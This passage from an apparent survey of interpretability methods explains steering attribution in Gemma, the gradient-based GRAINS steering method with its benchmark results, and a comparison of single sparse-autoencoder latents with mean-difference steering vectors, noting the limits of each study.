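In Gemma, steering attribution pointed to the MLP at layer 45, eight layers after the injection. The most prominent latent there promotes "No" and becomes less active when the researchers inject a concept. They had already identified this latent separately by multiplying each latent's activation by its direct effect on the "Yes" and "No" logits, and had tested it by intervention.

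Those interventions provide the stronger evidence. Replacing the layer's MLP output with its unsteered average lowered the detection rate from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. Restoring up to 200 "No" latents to their unsteered values lowered it from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying their steered values into runs without an injection raised the rate to at most 25.1 per cent, so these latents account for much but not all of the effect.

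Removing the 200 latents that most promoted "Yes" by the same direct-effect score made no meaningful difference to detection, and copying them into other runs produced almost no detection. That score leaves out a latent's effects through later layers, which steering attribution includes.

### Using gradients to choose the tokens

Attribution can also improve the contrast itself. A typical contrast compares two whole prompts or replies, although only a few words may matter. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use integrated gradients to find those words, then build a steering vector from the change in activation when they are hidden:

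1. Score the model's preference with M = log p(good reply) − log p(bad reply).
2. Calculate how much each input token contributes to M, averaging the gradient over five steps from a blank input to the real one.
3. Hide the three tokens that most favour the good reply and record how the final token's activation changes at each layer. Do the same for the three that most favour the bad reply.
4. Take the first principal component of each set of changes over 50 examples, and subtract the second component from the first.

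The two components must have consistent signs before the subtraction. During generation, the method adds the resulting vectors at every layer and token, then rescales each activation to its original length. This step needs no gradients. Building the vectors took about 96 seconds on one GPU.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, Toxigen tests toxicity, and FaithEval tests whether answers stick to a given text. MMLU measures general knowledge, which steering should not change. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

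| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.2 | 51.2 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| LoRA | 40.7 | 58.8 | 69.9 | 67.7 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 44.6 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| GRAINS | 47.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 69.2 |

The gains over contrastive activation addition are modest on the three target benchmarks, at 1.6 to 2.8 points. The difference on MMLU is much larger, but rescaling the activations may explain some of it. Nguyen and colleagues ran each competing method with its original set-up and did not match the methods for side effects, so weaker steering might have prevented much of contrastive activation addition's loss on MMLU.

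GRAINS also did well in Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 62.3 per cent over the three target benchmarks, compared with 60.6 for LoRA and 59.7 for contrastive activation addition. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which answers questions about images, it lowered the hallucination rate from 0.624 to 0.514. But LoRA did slightly better than GRAINS on FaithEval in Qwen and had a lower hallucination rate in Qwen's vision model.

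Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the gradients mattered by changing only how they chose the tokens. Llama's average accuracy on the three benchmarks was 52.8 per cent with random tokens, 55.4 with plain gradients, 58.2 with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and 59.8 with integrated gradients. Choosing tokens with integrated gradients rather than at random therefore raised accuracy by about seven points. The gain over no steering is less certain, because the unsteered Toxigen score is 48.1 in this comparison and 51.2 in the main results.

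The way one combines and applies the vectors can matter as much as using attribution to choose tokens. Replacing the principal components with plain averages lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA accuracy from 59.9 to 56.2 per cent, which removed the improvement over contrastive activation addition (56.7 per cent). Steering only at the last prompt token gave 53.9 per cent.

### One SAE latent or a mean difference?

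A researcher who has found a promising latent still has to decide whether to steer with its direction or with the mean difference. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared the two on Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters, without using gradients. Xie found the latents most active at the last token of prompts with an instruction or worked examples, and discarded those that were also among the most active in prompts without either.

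The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of mathematics word problems.

| Task | Mean difference | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 2B model | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| GSM8K, 9B model | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| SVAMP, 9B model | 54.5 | 68.6 |
| Write in JSON, 9B model | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| Write in lower case, 9B model | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| Write in capitals, 9B model | 65.5 | 81.6 |

The single latent did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and mathematics test. On SVAMP, steering with the mean difference lowered the larger model's score below the 64.7 per cent it got without steering. Results on the formatting tasks were split between the two methods, which were about equal at making the model answer in another language. Xie found no suitable latent for making the model include particular words, because nearly the same latents were active with and without the instruction.

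A mean difference can combine many latents, which may explain its success with JSON. Xie tested three latents whose automatic labels mentioned JSON, and they produced valid output in 43.9, 25.6 and 0 per cent of cases. The labels were also a poor guide for lower case, where the two latents that worked seemed to represent audio and punctuation. Choosing a latent by its label would have failed on both tasks, while a steering test on a few examples would have shown which latents worked.

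The comparison is limited because Xie ran each experiment once, used different strengths for the two kinds of vector, and did not match them for side effects. In the mathematics tests, a constant push along a latent often made the model repeat a word such as "Since" until the output was useless. Xie avoided this by starting with a strong push and reducing it almost to nothing over the first eight or nine tokens.

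Under that schedule, steering has little time to do more than influence how the answer begins. Adding a single word to the prompt, "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one, gave accuracy within 1.1 points of steering with the latent on all four mathematics tests. Steering with the mean difference similarly made the larger model start with "First", and supplying that word gave 53.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 53.4 for steering. Eight worked examples in the prompt gave 69.6 per cent. Anyone who claims to have found a direction for reasoning should therefore compare the steered model with an unsteered one that starts its answer with the same word.
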